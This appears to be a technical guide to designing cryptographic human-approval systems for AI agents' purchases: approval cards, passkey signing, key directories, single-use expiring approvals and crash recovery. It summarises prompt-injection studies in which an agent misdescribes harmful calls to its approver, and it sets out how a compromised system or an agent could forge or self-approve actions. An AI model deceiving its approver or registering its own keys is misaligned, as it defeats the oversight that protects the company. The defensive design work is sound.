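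The EU is replacing its payment law but keeping this rule. The agreed text (Council of the EU, 2026) requires remote payments to be linked to a specific amount and payee, and extends this requirement, or a measure with the same effect, to some payments made by holding a device near a terminal. According to *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (The Paypers, 2026), the European Parliament plans to vote on the package around 14 December 2026, and most of it would apply only from late 2028 or 2029. These rules bind payment firms, so the purchasing company would be choosing to apply the principle to its internal approvals.

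### What to do with the agent's explanation

The card above omits the agent's reason for the order. A reason can help the director, who may wonder why the plant needs three pumps at once. But an agent acting on a forged email could give a convincing reason for the wrong order, and the governing system can't check a claim like "these replace the pumps that failed last week" the way it can check the total against the descriptor.

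ASU therefore keeps the explanation out of the descriptor and shows it in a closed box with a label saying the agent wrote it and it may be false. Bernstein's *Approval cards v2*, the documentation for an open-source project, instead describes one digest that covers everything on the card, including the agent's stated intent, the estimated impact and the procedure for undoing the action. The approver's decision must quote that digest, so an investigator can later prove what the approver read.

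That is useful evidence, but the documented card has a serious gap because its action field contains only the tool's name and a digest of the arguments. If the screen showed only the listed fields, the director would see `place_order` and a string of letters and digits, and she would have to rely on the agent to tell her the price. The company can get the benefits of both designs by keeping a digest of the action, which the enforcement point compares with the order before releasing it, and a digest of the full card for its records.

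Kodathala and colleagues measured how much the explanation matters. They replayed tasks from AgentDojo, a public benchmark that pairs ordinary assistant tasks with harmful instructions planted by an outsider, and inserted the harmful calls before the last important call in each task. In each of the resulting 609 pairs of tasks and attacks, the agent requested the harmful call but claimed it was the one the user wanted. A simulated approver then decided whether to allow the call, and the researchers took the outcome from a mock ledger of what ran. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

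| What the approver sees | Approver that compares the display with the task | Approver that trusts the agent's text |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's description | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Payee and amount only | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Full card with the agent's explanation | 0.03 | 0.54 |
| Full card without the explanation | 0.03 | 0.05 |

Generating the card from the call removed nearly all the successful attacks for the approver that compares. The remaining 0.03 came from actions that the policy allowed without asking anyone, such as fetching a web page, so no card could have stopped them. The full card made no difference for the approver that trusts the agent when it included the agent's explanation. Even the short card did better, because it had no room for that explanation.

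Both approvers are poor stand-ins for a real finance director. The first is a program that compares the entire card with the one the task should produce, which the researchers describe as an upper bound that no person would reach. The second reads only the prominent fields and misses some changes, including one in five to the first part of an email address. In a separate scripted test with false descriptions, attacks on the second approver succeeded every time when it saw the agent's text and 10% of the time when it saw the card. But the researchers chose how often this approver misses changes, and the study had no human participants, so it can show what information a card makes available but not how often people would use it.

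Leaving out the agent's explanation is the safer default. The director can get the reason from the plant supervisor, who asked for the pumps and can enter a comment under her own login. If the company does show the agent's explanation, it should stay hidden until the director has seen the rest of the card.

### Language models reading the same cards

Some companies already let a language model approve an agent's actions. Kodathala and colleagues gave 15 models 34 requests, of which 23 were harmful and 11 were harmless but looked slightly unusual. One of the harmful requests was the email with a secret extra recipient, described earlier. Each model judged three versions of every request, which showed the user's task with the agent's description, the full card, or the card without the explanation. It judged each version four times, for a total of 6,120 decisions across all models.

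Overall, the models refused 30% of the harmful actions when shown the agent's description and 98% when shown the card. Individual models ranged from 13% to 52% with the description and from 90% to 100% with the card. When the harm lay in an extra recipient, hidden text or a false account of the action, the description did not reveal it, and the models missed every case. With the card, they caught all of these cases. They did worst with the card on visible but plausible substitutions, such as an account number with two digits swapped, refusing 88%. The card does not show which account number is correct, so the governing system should itself check the number against the supplier register.

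The explanation hardly affected these models, unlike the simulated approver that trusts the agent. Removing it changed at most two of 34 decisions for any model. The models had instructions to approve only what the user had asked for, and they seem to have used the verified fields when they had them. This does not show that a busy person would do the same.

When shown the card, the models also refused 16% of the harmless requests, whereas they refused none when shown the agent's description. To avoid using real content, the researchers had filled messages and files with text such as "<report placeholder>", which appeared on the card but not in the description. The models gave the placeholder as their reason in 88 of the 103 refusals, and without those the rate would be about 2%. The placeholders explain little of the improvement on harmful requests, since the models would still have caught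 92% of them if every refusal that mentioned a placeholder counted as a miss.

The 11 harmless requests can't predict how often a model or a person would refuse ordinary purchases, because there are too few of them and they were made awkward on purpose. But a real company could easily run into the placeholder problem. If the pump order contained an internal code such as "ITEM-TBC" where the director expected a product name, she might reasonably refuse it. The system should look up such codes before it displays the card, and show the name from the company's catalogue beside the code that Harlow Pumps will receive.

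## Signing with the approver's own key

When the finance director presses "Approve", the company needs proof that she did so. The enforcement point needs it before releasing the pump order, and an auditor may ask for it a year later. The governing system could record her decision in its database, it could sign a statement that she approved, or her phone could sign the order with a key that only she can use. While the governing system is honest, all three serve equally well. The difference appears if an intruder or a dishonest administrator takes control of it:

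| Proof | What a compromised governing system could fabricate | What an outsider could later verify |
|---|---|---|
| Database entry | Any approval, by anyone, with any date | Only that the entry exists |
| Statement signed by the governing system | Any new approval, because the system holds the signing key | That the system issued the statement and nobody has altered it since |
| Signature from the approver's device | No signature from the director's key, though the system might mislead her about what she is signing or register a false key in her name | That the director's key signed this exact order |

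A server that keeps the director's key and signs on her behalf belongs in the middle row, even if it records the result as her signature. Schrock's draft on authorisation receipts classifies keys by who holds them for this reason. It recommends keys that stay in the approver's device and accepts software keys where a device is impractical. It includes a third class, keys held by the operator of the approval service, only to describe older deployments. Anyone who receives a signature made with such a key should treat it as the operator's own claim.

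### A passkey approval of the pump order

A passkey is a private key held on a phone or security key and used through Web Authentication (WebAuthn), a web standard. People normally use passkeys to log in. The website sends a fresh value called a challenge, the device signs it, and the website checks the signature with the matching public key. In ASU, the reference design by Kodathala and colleagues, the gateway computes the challenge from the action, so an ordinary passkey can sign an approval. For the pumps, the procedure would be:

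1. The governing system computes the digest of the stored action descriptor and puts it into a short approval statement.
2. It computes the digest of that statement, which becomes the challenge.
3. The director opens the governing system's approval page on her phone and reads the card.
4. She presses "Approve" and unlocks the passkey with her fingerprint or PIN.
5. The phone signs the challenge together with the page's web address and two markers, which record whether she touched the device and whether she unlocked it.
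6. The verifier computes the digest of the order that is about to run, rebuilds the statement around it and compares the resulting challenge with the signed one. It then checks the address, the markers and the signature itself.

If someone changed the order to four pumps after step 5, the challenge in step 6 would differ and the check would fail. The signature covers these fields:

| Signed field | Why it is there |
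|---|---|
| A label such as "purchase approval, version 1" | A signature made for a login cannot count as an approval |
| Digest of the action descriptor | Ties the signature to three pumps, $45,000 and Harlow Pumps |
| Request number and nonce | Distinguish this request from a later identical one |
| Digest of the authority table | Shows which rules were in force |
| Approver | Ties the request to the finance director |
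| Receiving service | An approval for the test ordering system is worthless in the live one |
| Issue and expiry times | Limit how long the approval can be used |
| Digest of a standing grant, or "none" | If she agreed to similar future orders, her signature covers their limits |
| Web address of the approval page, added by her phone | A signature collected by a page at another address fails |
| Touch and unlock markers, added by her phone | Show that someone used the device and passed its lock |

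ASU's challenge contains the label, the action digest, the approval's number, the nonce and the digest of any standing grant. The fields for the approver, receiving service, authority table and separate times come from Schrock's draft.

The statement needs an unambiguous format. If a program joined the values end to end, request 773 with nonce 19 and request 7731 with nonce 9 would both produce "77319", and a signature on one would also be valid for the other. ASU avoids this by writing the statement as named fields in a fixed order.

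Gervais explains in *What proof of human presence must mean when AI agents ask* that WebAuthn's user-presence marker normally requires only a touch, whereas its user-verification marker may involve a PIN, a password or a biometric check. An approval system should require verification, as both ASU and Schrock's draft do, because anyone who picked up an unlocked security key could touch it. The verification marker does not show which method the person used, so a colleague who knew the director's PIN could still pass. Gervais also distinguishes intending to log in from approving a particular business action. In the procedure above, the action digest links the approval to that action.

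The phone signs the challenge without displaying it, since a challenge is only a string of characters. The page determines what the director sees, so the card has to come from the stored descriptor.

The approver should sign refusals too. Schrock's draft requires this so that a refusal is as attributable as an approval. A compromised governing system could still suppress her refusal but could not turn it into a signed approval.

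### Shared secrets in aiAuthZ

*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026), a preprint that preceded ASU, describes a gateway that shares a separate secret key with each user instead of using approvers' private keys. When a user writes to the agent, software on the user's side computes a message authentication code over the user's identity, the session, a digest of the message, a nonce and the time. The gateway then ties the agent's next calls to that user's permissions. In the pump example, this would show that the plant supervisor asked for the pumps, but not that the finance director approved the order, because aiAuthZ has no step in which a person approves a particular action.

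The gateway also issues receipts as QR codes, which contain a code computed with the user's key. In tests under eight conditions, including heavy image compression, screenshots and cropping, an average of 94% of the receipts still verified. The checker accepted none of 25 receipts made with the wrong key. By contrast, a public-key signature over the image file verified only when the file was unchanged.

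That comparison reflects the packaging more than the keys. The QR code survives a screenshot because it contains the signed text and has error correction. It also has room for a public-key signature, so a company can have receipts that survive a screenshot and can still be verified independently.

A shared secret can't prove to third parties that the approver authorized an action because, as Kodathala acknowledges, the gateway could produce a valid code itself. In the ASU study's formal model, replacing the passkey with a shared secret removed only this proof and left the protections against the agent intact.

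Shared secrets are faster, which matters when software has to authenticate every message, and aiAuthZ's decisions take at most 0.03 milliseconds. The difference hardly matters for approvals, because verifying a passkey approval in ASU took a median of 3.4 milliseconds, far less time than the director needs to read the order.

### Who signs in the IBM, Auth0 and Yubico flow

In 2026, IBM presented an approval flow built with Auth0, which sells login services, and Yubico, which makes the YubiKey security key. An IBM agent proposes an action, and a policy engine determines whether a person must approve it. If approval is needed, Auth0 contacts the approver through Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA), a standard that lets an application ask a login service to reach someone on a separate device. Auth0's *Secure “Human in the Loop” Interactions for AI Agents* explains that the agent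 can pause for the answer without disrupting its workflow. The approver sees a request such as "Approve $500,000 transfer to Vendor X" and, for the riskiest actions, must tap a YubiKey.

IBM says that this provides non-repudiation. Whether it does depends on what each party signs:

| Part of the flow | Who produces it | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the transfer | The system that requests approval | What that system asked the approver to authorise |
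| YubiKey tap | The approver's security key | That someone with the key was present |
| Token that allows the action | The login service | That the login service accepted the answer |

According to Kodathala and colleagues, CIBA produces a bearer token, which works for whoever holds it, rather than a user's signature over the details. IBM describes the tap as "cryptographic proof of presence" but does not say that the YubiKey signs the amount or the payee. If the key signs only an ordinary login challenge, the tap is the same for a $500 transfer as for a $500,000 one. The link between the person and the amount then depends on the vendors' records, so the flow belongs in the middle row of the first table.

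TechRadar's *Why human-in-the-loop authorization is essential for securing AI agents*, written by a product manager at Yubico, says organisations must prove cryptographically that an authorised human approved the specific action. A security key can meet this requirement if the challenge it signs includes a digest of the action. Buyers should therefore ask which value the key signs and whether an auditor could recompute it from the action's details.

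CIBA is still useful for reaching the director on a device the agent does not control, and it can work alongside her signature. Schrock's draft lets a login service check the signed approval and attach it to the token it issues, so the company would not have to replace its login system.

In September 2026, the biometrics company iProov published the experimental Human Approval and Presence Specification (HAPS). It links a provider's assertion that a person was present and approved to a machine-readable action, according to Biometric Update's *iProov’s experimental HAPS protocol aims to close governance gaps for AI agents*. In iProov's own service, the approver reads the action and completes a face check, then iProov, rather than the approver, signs a credential for that action. A compromised governing system could not make this credential, but iProov could, so an outsider must trust iProov's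 account of who approved. The face check does guard against someone using a borrowed PIN, which a passkey alone does not. Tsipursky, in *An AI agent’s biometric approval needs an expiration clock*, warns against merging the face match and the approval into one record, because the face stays the same when someone changes the order.

### Who checks the signature before the order goes out

Suppose the director's key never leaves her phone and the governing system checks every signature before placing an order. If that system also holds the company's password for Harlow Pumps' ordering site, anyone who controls the system can skip the check and place an order. The company could show afterwards that the director hadn't signed the order, which would help it investigate, but the pumps might already have shipped.

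The approver's key prevents misuse of the governing system only if another party checks the signature and that party alone can carry out the action. Schrock's draft defines three arrangements, which for the pumps would be:

| Arrangement | How it works | If someone takes over the governing system |
|---|---|---|
| Verified execution | A separate ordering service holds the supplier password and checks the director's signature itself | The service refuses any order without a valid signature |
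| Gated middleware | The governing system checks the signature and holds the password | It can place orders that nobody approved |
| Evidence only | Orders go out regardless, and the system keeps signed records | Nothing stops the order, though a missing record may reveal it |

The draft requires each implementation to declare which arrangement it uses, and forbids marketing claims that imply a stronger one. Gated middleware still protects the company from its agent, which is the more common worry. ASU's main mode is gated middleware, and Kodathala and colleagues say they assume the gateway and its credentials are trustworthy.

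ASU also has a mode in which the receiving service checks a short-lived token before it acts. But the gateway signs the token, so a compromised gateway could issue one without approval. To guard against that, the service has to check the director's own signature.

Harlow Pumps is unlikely to install software to check its customers' internal approvals. A customer can instead check them with a small ordering service that sits between its governing system and its suppliers and is run by a different team with separate administrators. For payments, the customer's bank could check approvals if it offered such a service. Either arrangement adds a system that can fail and delay orders, so a company might use it only for orders above, say, $20,000. The governing system must not keep a spare copy of the supplier password for orders above the threshold.

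The ordering service must also check approvals without relying on information from the governing system. If it relied on that system to determine whose approval an order needs, a genuine signature from the wrong approver, such as the purchasing manager, could release the pumps. The service needs its own trusted copies of the approvers' public keys and the authority table, and it should compute the digest from the order it is about to send.

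Even with independent checking, a compromised governing system could show the director a harmless order and have her phone sign a different one. For high-value actions, Schrock's draft therefore requires a second display that the approval service's operator did not write. The ordering service might send "3 pumps, $45,000, Harlow Pumps S-0412" to her phone through a separate channel, and she would compare it with the card before signing.

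### The EP receipts draft

Of these designs, Schrock's draft is the most detailed published attempt to let a receiving service check an approver's signature. "EP" stands for EMILIA Protocol, which is also the name of Schrock's company. Version 11, from August 2026, describes two packages of evidence.

An authorisation bundle exists before the action runs and contains the action, the statements prepared for the approvers, the approvers' signatures and proof that their keys are in the directory. A trust receipt exists afterwards and adds a record that the system used up the approval and proof that the receipt is in a signed log. Anyone with the right public keys can check a receipt offline.

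The bundle is the part that can stop an order. Before acting, the ordering service would:

- compute the action's digest again and confirm that every statement refers to it;
- confirm that the statements name this service and carry an identifier that it, or another component it trusts, issued for this request;
- check each signature against a key from a trusted directory;
- work out from current policy who must approve, and reject a bundle built around any other list;
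- check the time, whether policy has changed and, where policy demands it, whether anyone has revoked a key.

The result is SATISFIED, REFUSE or INDETERMINATE. INDETERMINATE applies when, for example, the service cannot reach the source of revocation information, and the draft forbids treating this result as a pass. If the result is SATISFIED, the service still has to decide whether to act, because the bundle is only evidence that people approved.

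The draft is one author's individual submission to the IETF. Its header lists "Standards Track" as the intended status, which is the author's aim and not an IETF endorsement. Internet-Drafts are works in progress, valid for at most six months, and version 11 expires on 10 February 2027.

Testing is at an early stage. The bundle check has one reference implementation and 27 test cases, all in the author's repository. An outside developer's verifier passed 164 tests in July 2026, but that was before version 11 appeared, so the result doesn't cover the bundle. According to the draft, its formal models of the approval process leave out the key directory, and the reference implementation does not yet apply the rule that downgrades a directory controlled by the operator. A company that adopts the design would have to implement and test that rule itself.

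### Enrolling keys and controlling the directory

A signature that verifies with "the finance director's key" is only as trustworthy as the process that registered the key. In ASU, registering a person's first passkey requires a one-time code delivered outside the agent's channels. Without this code, the agent could register its own key for an approver who had not yet enrolled. The company might enrol the director in person, with a security officer who checks her identity and watches her register her phone and a spare security key.

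Many passkeys can sync to a person's other devices through a cloud account, so they are only as safe as that account. At enrolment, some devices can supply a certificate showing that the key is bound to the hardware. Schrock's draft recommends keeping this certificate, since nobody can reconstruct it later from the signatures.

The directory then records which key belongs to whom. In the draft, each entry contains the approver's identifier, public key, key type, start and end dates, and roles. Whoever runs the directory vouches that each identifier belongs to a particular person, so the enrolment records matter as much as the cryptography.

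If the governing system alone controls the directory, it can add a key of its own under the director's name and sign with it. Schrock calls this "relocating the forgery rather than preventing it". In the draft, the organisation prevents this by signing the directory with a key that the operator of the approval service does not hold. If the operator has to run the directory, each new entry needs a second signature, from one of the organisation's administrators or from several approvers already enrolled. Without either safeguard, verifiers must treat every signature as the operator's own claim, however secure the approvers' phones are.

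*approval* (2026), a small open-source Go package, shows the simpler arrangement. The component that blocks or releases actions holds a list of approvers' public keys and accepts an approval only if one of those keys verifies the signature. This can suit a small team, but the system that the signatures are supposed to check still controls the list. The purchasing company could instead keep the list in its separate ordering service. By default, the approver signs the action's name but not its arguments, so a signature for `place_order` would be valid for an order of any size placed in the same run. To prevent this, the company would also have to put the order's digest in the package's optional target field.

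### Lost keys, revocation and departures

If the director loses her phone, whoever finds it still needs her fingerprint or PIN to sign. She should report the loss at once, and one administrator should be able to end the key's entry without a second administrator's approval, as with any other withdrawal of authority. She can then approve the pumps with her spare security key. If she has no spare, the request goes to her deputy.

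Replacing a key requires more care than revoking one. If the help desk registers new phones over the telephone, someone imitating the director's voice could obtain a valid key and bypass the in-person enrolment. The company should repeat the original identity check, require a second person's approval and notify the director through her existing contact details.

The company should keep the old public key after revoking it, so an auditor can still verify what the director signed last year. Schrock's draft allows this by ending the old entry and adding a new one. In *approval*, an administrator revokes a key by removing it from the list, so the company would need to archive the key separately.

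An offline check cannot reveal a later revocation. If the director approves the pumps at 10:00 and an administrator revokes her key at 11:00, the signature still verifies, correctly, because it was valid when she made it. But the ordering service needs to check the key's current status before releasing an order. The draft bases a key's validity on when the request was issued and leaves the check of current status to each company's policy. For a request that may wait two working days, that policy should require the check. Otherwise, the key of someone who left on Monday could still be accepted on Tuesday.

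When the director leaves the company, an administrator must revoke her keys and end her row in the authority table. If she instead moved to another job in the company, she would keep her keys but lose the $100,000 limit. Her successor should enrol a new key and never take over her old device, because if both had used the same key, an auditor could not tell which of them had signed.

### What ASU's proofs assume

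Kodathala and colleagues analysed ASU with Tamarin, a program that either proves a property of a protocol or finds a sequence of steps that breaks it. In their model, the agent chooses every call and every word of explanation, sees all the signatures and can send any message to the gateway. The model covers any number of sessions. They tested 53 statements about ASU and six weaker designs, and all came out as expected.

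The proofs rest on three assumptions:

- The approver decides from the card's trusted fields, not from the agent's explanation.
- Enrolment is closed, so only the approver can register her first key.
- The page is honest, and shows the card that belongs to the challenge it passes to the phone.

Some properties need fewer of these assumptions than others:

| What Tamarin proved | Assumptions needed |
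|---|---|
| One approval releases at most one action | None of the three |
| The approver's device signed the action that ran | Closed enrolment |
| An outsider with only the public key can confirm what the device signed | Closed enrolment |
| The approver herself approved the action that ran | All three |

The difference between the last two rows limits what the director's signature can prove about her intentions. The researchers removed the assumptions one at a time, and Tamarin found the expected failure in each case. When the approver relied on the agent's explanation, she agreed to pay 5 to Alice, while the card and the signature covered a payment of 500 to someone else. The signature was valid, but she had not knowingly approved that payment. A dishonest page had the same effect. With open enrolment, the agent registered the first key and approved its own calls.

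These results apply to a simplified model of ASU, not to its roughly 5,600 lines of code. The model also assumes a trustworthy gateway, so it provides no evidence that the design would withstand a compromised governing system.

The experiments found no security benefit from the phone itself. The researchers compared ASU with a version that showed the same trusted card on the agent's own computer, without a second device or a signature. Attack success was identical in 137 of 140 combinations of scenario and simulated approver, and in every test based on the AgentDojo benchmark. The other three combinations differed because only the phone version let the approver allow similar actions in future. That option cut attack success from 0.20 to 0.00 for an approver who sometimes missed a changed recipient. It raised the rate from 0.30 to 0.70 for a careless approver, because one hasty approval also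 covered later actions.

These tests compromised the agent but never the screen on its computer, so the second device, a phone, could hardly have helped. They show that a phone adds nothing while that screen is trustworthy, but they don't measure how often it is. The reasons to use a phone are that malicious software might reach the screen and that the signature may need to be shown to an outsider later.

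How much signing on a phone helps depends on where the agent runs. A programming assistant often runs on its user's laptop, where a fault that gives it control of the machine could also let it control the approval window, so a phone offers real separation. The purchasing agent runs on a server that the finance director never logs in to. Her laptop is already a separate device, and a passkey stored on it could sign the pump order just as well as one on her phone.

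## Making each approval expire and work only once

The finance director's signature on the pump order will still verify next month, but it proves only that her key signed an order for three pumps at $45,000. When the enforcement point releases the order, it has to confirm that the plant still needs the pumps and that the order hasn't already gone out.

A genuine approval can go wrong in three ways:

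| Fault | How it could happen with the pumps | Check that stops it |
|---|---|---|
| The approval works twice | A program retries the order, and Harlow Pumps ships six pumps | The enforcement point marks the approval as spent when it releases the order |
| The approval outlasts the facts behind it | The plant buys pumps elsewhere before the order goes out | An expiry time, and a new check of policy and facts at release |
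| The approval serves another request or session | The plant submits an identical order a week later, and the system attaches the old approval | The request number, nonce and receiving service that she signed must match the request about to run |

Comparing digests catches none of these, because the order itself is the same each time. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, the preprint on authorisation at release, examined 17 published security advisories from three agent products, and the flaws have all since been fixed. In 12, the approval didn't cover the action that ran, which a digest comparison can detect. In the other five, the preprint found that the approval had remained valid after the facts it depended on changed.

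### The release procedure

When the director's approval arrives, the enforcement point should do the following in order:

1. Verify her signature and confirm that she may approve this order now.
2. Compute the digest of the order about to go out and compare it with the one she signed. Compare the request number, nonce and receiving service too.
3. Check that the approval has not expired and that nobody has revoked it, her key or the agent's authority.
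4. Run the current policy again, including the supplier's status, the quote and the budget.
5. Consume the approval and release the order in one indivisible step.

If the supplier register is down at step 4, the order waits and the approval stays unspent until it expires. Step 5 can be a single conditional update in the ordering service's database:

```sql
UPDATE approvals
SET state = 'consumed'
WHERE request_id = 'REQ-7731'
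  AND state = 'approved'
  AND expires_at > now();
```

If two copies of the ordering program try to release the pumps at the same time, only one changes the row. The other changes nothing and must stop. If the director withdraws her approval before the release, the same row changes from "approved" to "revoked", and the program can no longer release the order. The database transaction that marks the approval as spent should also place the order in a queue for sending, so that a crash can't leave a spent approval with no queued order, or a queued order with an unspent approval.

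Facts can also change between steps 4 and 5, so the ordering service should confirm in step 5 that the records it read in step 4 still have the same version numbers. The protected services in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* likewise refused actions that had lost their authority after passing an earlier check. The preprint also found that three of five models avoided nearly all unauthorised actions by themselves when they had the rule in their instructions and timely notice of a change, but the other two did less well.

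Schrock's draft applies a stricter test at step 4. The digest of the current policy must equal the digest in the signed approval, so any edit to the authority table voids every waiting approval, even if the edit concerns only gaskets. The rule adopted earlier requires an approval to satisfy both the old and the current table. This avoids needless repeat approvals, but the company must keep old versions of the table in a form that the software can still evaluate.

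Single use also depends on one shared record of which approvals have been used. If two ordering services kept separate records, each could release the pumps once. Schrock therefore promises single use only among services that share one store, and warns that a receipt checked offline cannot show whether another service has already used the approval. Naming one receiving service in the signed statement prevents reuse at a second service, provided that all copies of the named service use the same database.

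### How SUDP ties an approval to one operation

Yu, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *SUDP*, a preprint, describe a protocol that lets an agent use a password or access key without ever seeing it. A separate program, the custodian, holds the secret. For the pump order, this would be the company's password for Harlow Pumps' ordering site, and the protocol would run as follows:

1. The agent proposes an exact operation.
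2. The custodian creates a random freshness token, valid for a few minutes, and sends it to the approver with the operation.
3. The approver reads the operation and signs a value computed from the operation and the token.
4. The custodian strikes the token off its list, checks the expiry time, recomputes the value and verifies the signature.
5. If every check passes, the custodian performs the operation and gives the agent only the result.

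The signed value is

```
H(label, freshness token, H(operation))
```

where H is a hash function and the label marks the value as an approval. The operation also contains its own expiry time and the number of times it may run, which can be one or unlimited.

The custodian marks the token as used even if a later check fails, so nobody can keep presenting it until an attempt passes. An approver who is at her screen can easily sign again. But the finance director may be in a meeting when a lookup fails, so the release procedure above uses up her approval last. She also has four working hours to answer, so if tokens last only minutes, the company would have to create hers when she opens the card.

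Yu and colleagues measured only speed. A call through the custodian took 1.21 milliseconds, compared with 0.45 for a direct call, excluding the time a person needs to approve it. They prove by hand that executions stay within the signed limits, and leave computer-checked proofs to later work. The proof assumes that nobody alters the custodian's list of tokens and accepted approvals while an approval is valid. Ordinary crash recovery can break that assumption if the list is stored in the wrong place.

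### Why the agent's saved state cannot hold the record

Suppose the company recorded the use of an approval only in the agent's checkpoints, the saved copies from which it resumes after a crash:

| Time | Event | "Used" flag |
|---|---|---|
| 10:01 | The agent saves a checkpoint | No |
| 10:02 | The pump order goes out | Yes |
| 10:03 | The server crashes before the next checkpoint | Lost |
| 10:04 | The agent resumes from the 10:01 copy | No |
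| 10:05 | A second pump order goes out | Yes |

The company has bought six pumps, even though nobody tampered with anything. In five of the agent runtimes that Kodathala and colleagues audited, an approved call ran a second time after they restored an earlier state, because the approval had no nonce or expiry time of its own. The newest version of Agno they tested no longer ran a resubmitted call twice, but it still repeated a call after they restored an earlier state.

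*ACRFence* (2026), a preprint, tested this problem with a simulated bank and other simulated services. All ten runs that restored a checkpoint produced a duplicate action, and none of the ten runs without a restore did. The simulated bank could detect a repeated transaction identifier, but that helps only if the identifier stays the same. According to the preprint survey *Always-On Agents* (2026), a model tends to write a slightly different request after a restore, so the outside service treats it as new. The survey found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 works, so the evidence on remedies is thin.

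The company should therefore record used approvals in the ordering service's database, which the agent cannot write to and which is not rolled back when the agent is restored. If the resumed agent asks for REQ-7731 again, the service finds that the approval has already been used and returns the stored result. *Resume Means Resume* (2026), a preprint that specifies how workflow software should save and resume its work, also requires that a person's answer take effect only once and that a different answer lead to a different branch. If the director refuses after a restart, the workflow must not continue along a path it saved when she approved.

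If an administrator restores the ordering service's database from last night's backup, an approval that the director gave before the backup and the service used afterwards will look unused. Before sending any more orders, the company should cancel every approval issued before the restore and compare its records with its suppliers' order lists. Short approval lifetimes help because few approvals from before the backup would still be valid.

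### A crash after the approval is spent

Suppose the ordering service consumes the approval, sends the order and crashes before Harlow Pumps replies. After restarting, it can't tell whether the order arrived. The preprint *Safe to Resume?* (2026) points out that changing the order of the steps can't solve this:

| When the service records the order as sent | What a crash between the two steps leaves | Likely result after restart |
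|---|---|---|
| After sending it | An order with no record | The service sends it again |
| Before sending it | A record with no order | The service never sends it |

The remedy is the retry described earlier, using a transaction number that Harlow Pumps recognises. The ordering service must create that number when it consumes the approval, because an agent might choose a new one after a restart. A retry with the same number doesn't use the approval twice, because it completes the purchase that the director already approved.

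Asking the director to approve again looks more careful but can cause the duplicate. Her second approval would produce a new transaction number, so if the first order did arrive, Harlow Pumps would ship both. She also has no way of knowing whether it arrived. The service should ask Harlow Pumps first:

| What the ordering service learns | What it does |
|---|---|
| Harlow Pumps has the order | Records the result and closes the request |
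| Harlow Pumps has no such order, and the approval is still in date | Sends the same order with the same number |
| Harlow Pumps has no such order, and the approval has expired | Asks Harlow Pumps to reject the old number if it turns up late, then asks the director again |
| Harlow Pumps doesn't answer or doesn't use transaction numbers | Holds the order until a person has phoned Harlow Pumps |

The $45,000 stays reserved until the answer is clear. Schrock requires implementers of his draft to pass a test of this situation, in which a timeout must return INDETERMINATE and must not trigger a blind retry. The supplier also has to keep transaction numbers long enough to recognize a late retry. If Harlow Pumps deleted them after 24 hours, a retry two days later could still create a second order.

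### How long an approval should last

The time limits set earlier govern how long the director has to answer. An approval's lifetime governs how long the enforcement point may act on her answer. Published figures vary:

| Source | Lifetime | What it applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Minutes | The freshness token |
| Tsipursky | 5 minutes | An example of a narrowly defined permission |
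| Schrock | 15 minutes | An example approval, counted from when the system issues the request |
| Gait | 1 hour by default, 15 to 30 minutes for high-risk operations | Approval tokens |

The last row comes from Gait's *Approval Runbook (Epic A4.3)*, a vendor's operating guide for software that checks agents' tool calls. The figures are defaults and illustrations, and none of the four sources supports its figure with measurements.

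In Schrock's example, the approver signs about three and a half minutes after the system issues the request, and the action is complete 22 seconds later. A 15-minute window gives that approver plenty of time, but it could easily expire before the finance director opens the card. Her window should start when she opens the card or when she signs.

How long an approval lasts should depend on what the system can't check at release. The system can look up the supplier's status and the quote however old the approval is, but it can't check whether the director has since heard that the plant may close. The ordering service needs only seconds to send the pump order, so a limit of 15 minutes from her signature allows for a short outage and leaves little time for her reasons to go out of date. A much shorter limit would mean more repeat requests to a busy person.

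Gait's guide says to deny an action if its token has expired, and to issue a new token. The new token should require a new decision from the director, because otherwise the expiry time would achieve nothing. An approval with no expiry time should count as expired.

An approval's expiry time should be a fixed date and time, such as 10:15 UTC on 8 October 2026. If the saved agent state said "15 minutes from now", each restore would renew the approval. *Safe to Resume?* found 1,357 references in saved agent state whose meaning depends on outside conditions, such as "current timestamp".

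### When the price rises to $47,500

The director approves the pumps at $45,000. Before the order goes out, Harlow Pumps adds a $2,500 delivery surcharge, raising the total to $47,500. The director may approve up to $100,000, so the entitlement check passes, but the digest no longer matches and the order stops.

The system should cancel the first approval and send her a new card that shows both totals and the difference. If it left the first approval in place and Harlow Pumps then dropped the surcharge, the company would hold valid approvals for two orders. Tsipursky discusses a similar purchase, in which a revised spreadsheet changes the quantity and destination two minutes after approval. He would void an approval when its terms change "materially", but software needs a numeric threshold, which the approver should choose.

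Suppose the director had signed a 5% tolerance along with the order. The highest permitted total would be $47,250, so the order would still stop, by $250. With a 10% tolerance, the maximum would be $49,500 and the order would go out. The enforcement point can check this without loosening any other field:

```
allowed(order) =
    order.total_cents <= signed_maximum
    and digest(order with total_cents set to 4500000) = approved_digest
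```

The second condition puts the approved total back into the new order and compares digests, so a change to the supplier, quantity or address still blocks the order. The new total is always compared with the original $45,000, because if each accepted total became the new baseline, a series of small increases could raise it without limit.

The card has to show the maximum as prominently as the expected price, and the system has to use the maximum to choose the approver and reserve the money. A $98,000 order with a 5% tolerance could reach $102,900, which exceeds the director's limit and needs approval from two officers. The agent shouldn't see the tolerance, since it might reveal the figure to the supplier while negotiating. For a single large order, I would leave the tolerance out. Asking the director again takes a few minutes, whereas a 10% tolerance risks up to $4,500. A tolerance makes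 more sense for prices that move daily, such as those in a foreign currency.

### Standing grants

A tolerance lets one order vary, while a standing grant covers several orders. Suppose the plant needs a pump seal kit from Harlow Pumps every month for about $6,500, which is above the agent's $5,000 limit. Six identical requests would take up an approver's time and teach her little. A grant for them might read:

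| Field | Limit |
|---|---|
| Supplier, bank account, item, quantity and delivery address | Exactly as approved |
| Amount | At most $7,000 per order |
| Number of orders | 6 |
| Total | $40,000 |
| Valid until | 31 March 2027 |
| Valid for | This purchasing agent and this ordering service |

The purchasing manager may approve any one of these orders, but their total exceeds her $20,000 limit, so the grant has to go to the finance director.

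ASU builds such a grant from the action the user has just approved, and the agent has no part in writing it. Only the amount, up to a cap, and free text, up to a length limit, may vary, while recipients, accounts, file paths and web addresses stay fixed. Each grant covers one tool in one session, which would be too narrow for monthly orders, so the purchasing company names the agent and the service instead. The company should also allow no changes to the free text, because a note to Harlow Pumps saying "please send two kits" could change the purchase, and ASU's formal proofs don't cover free text.

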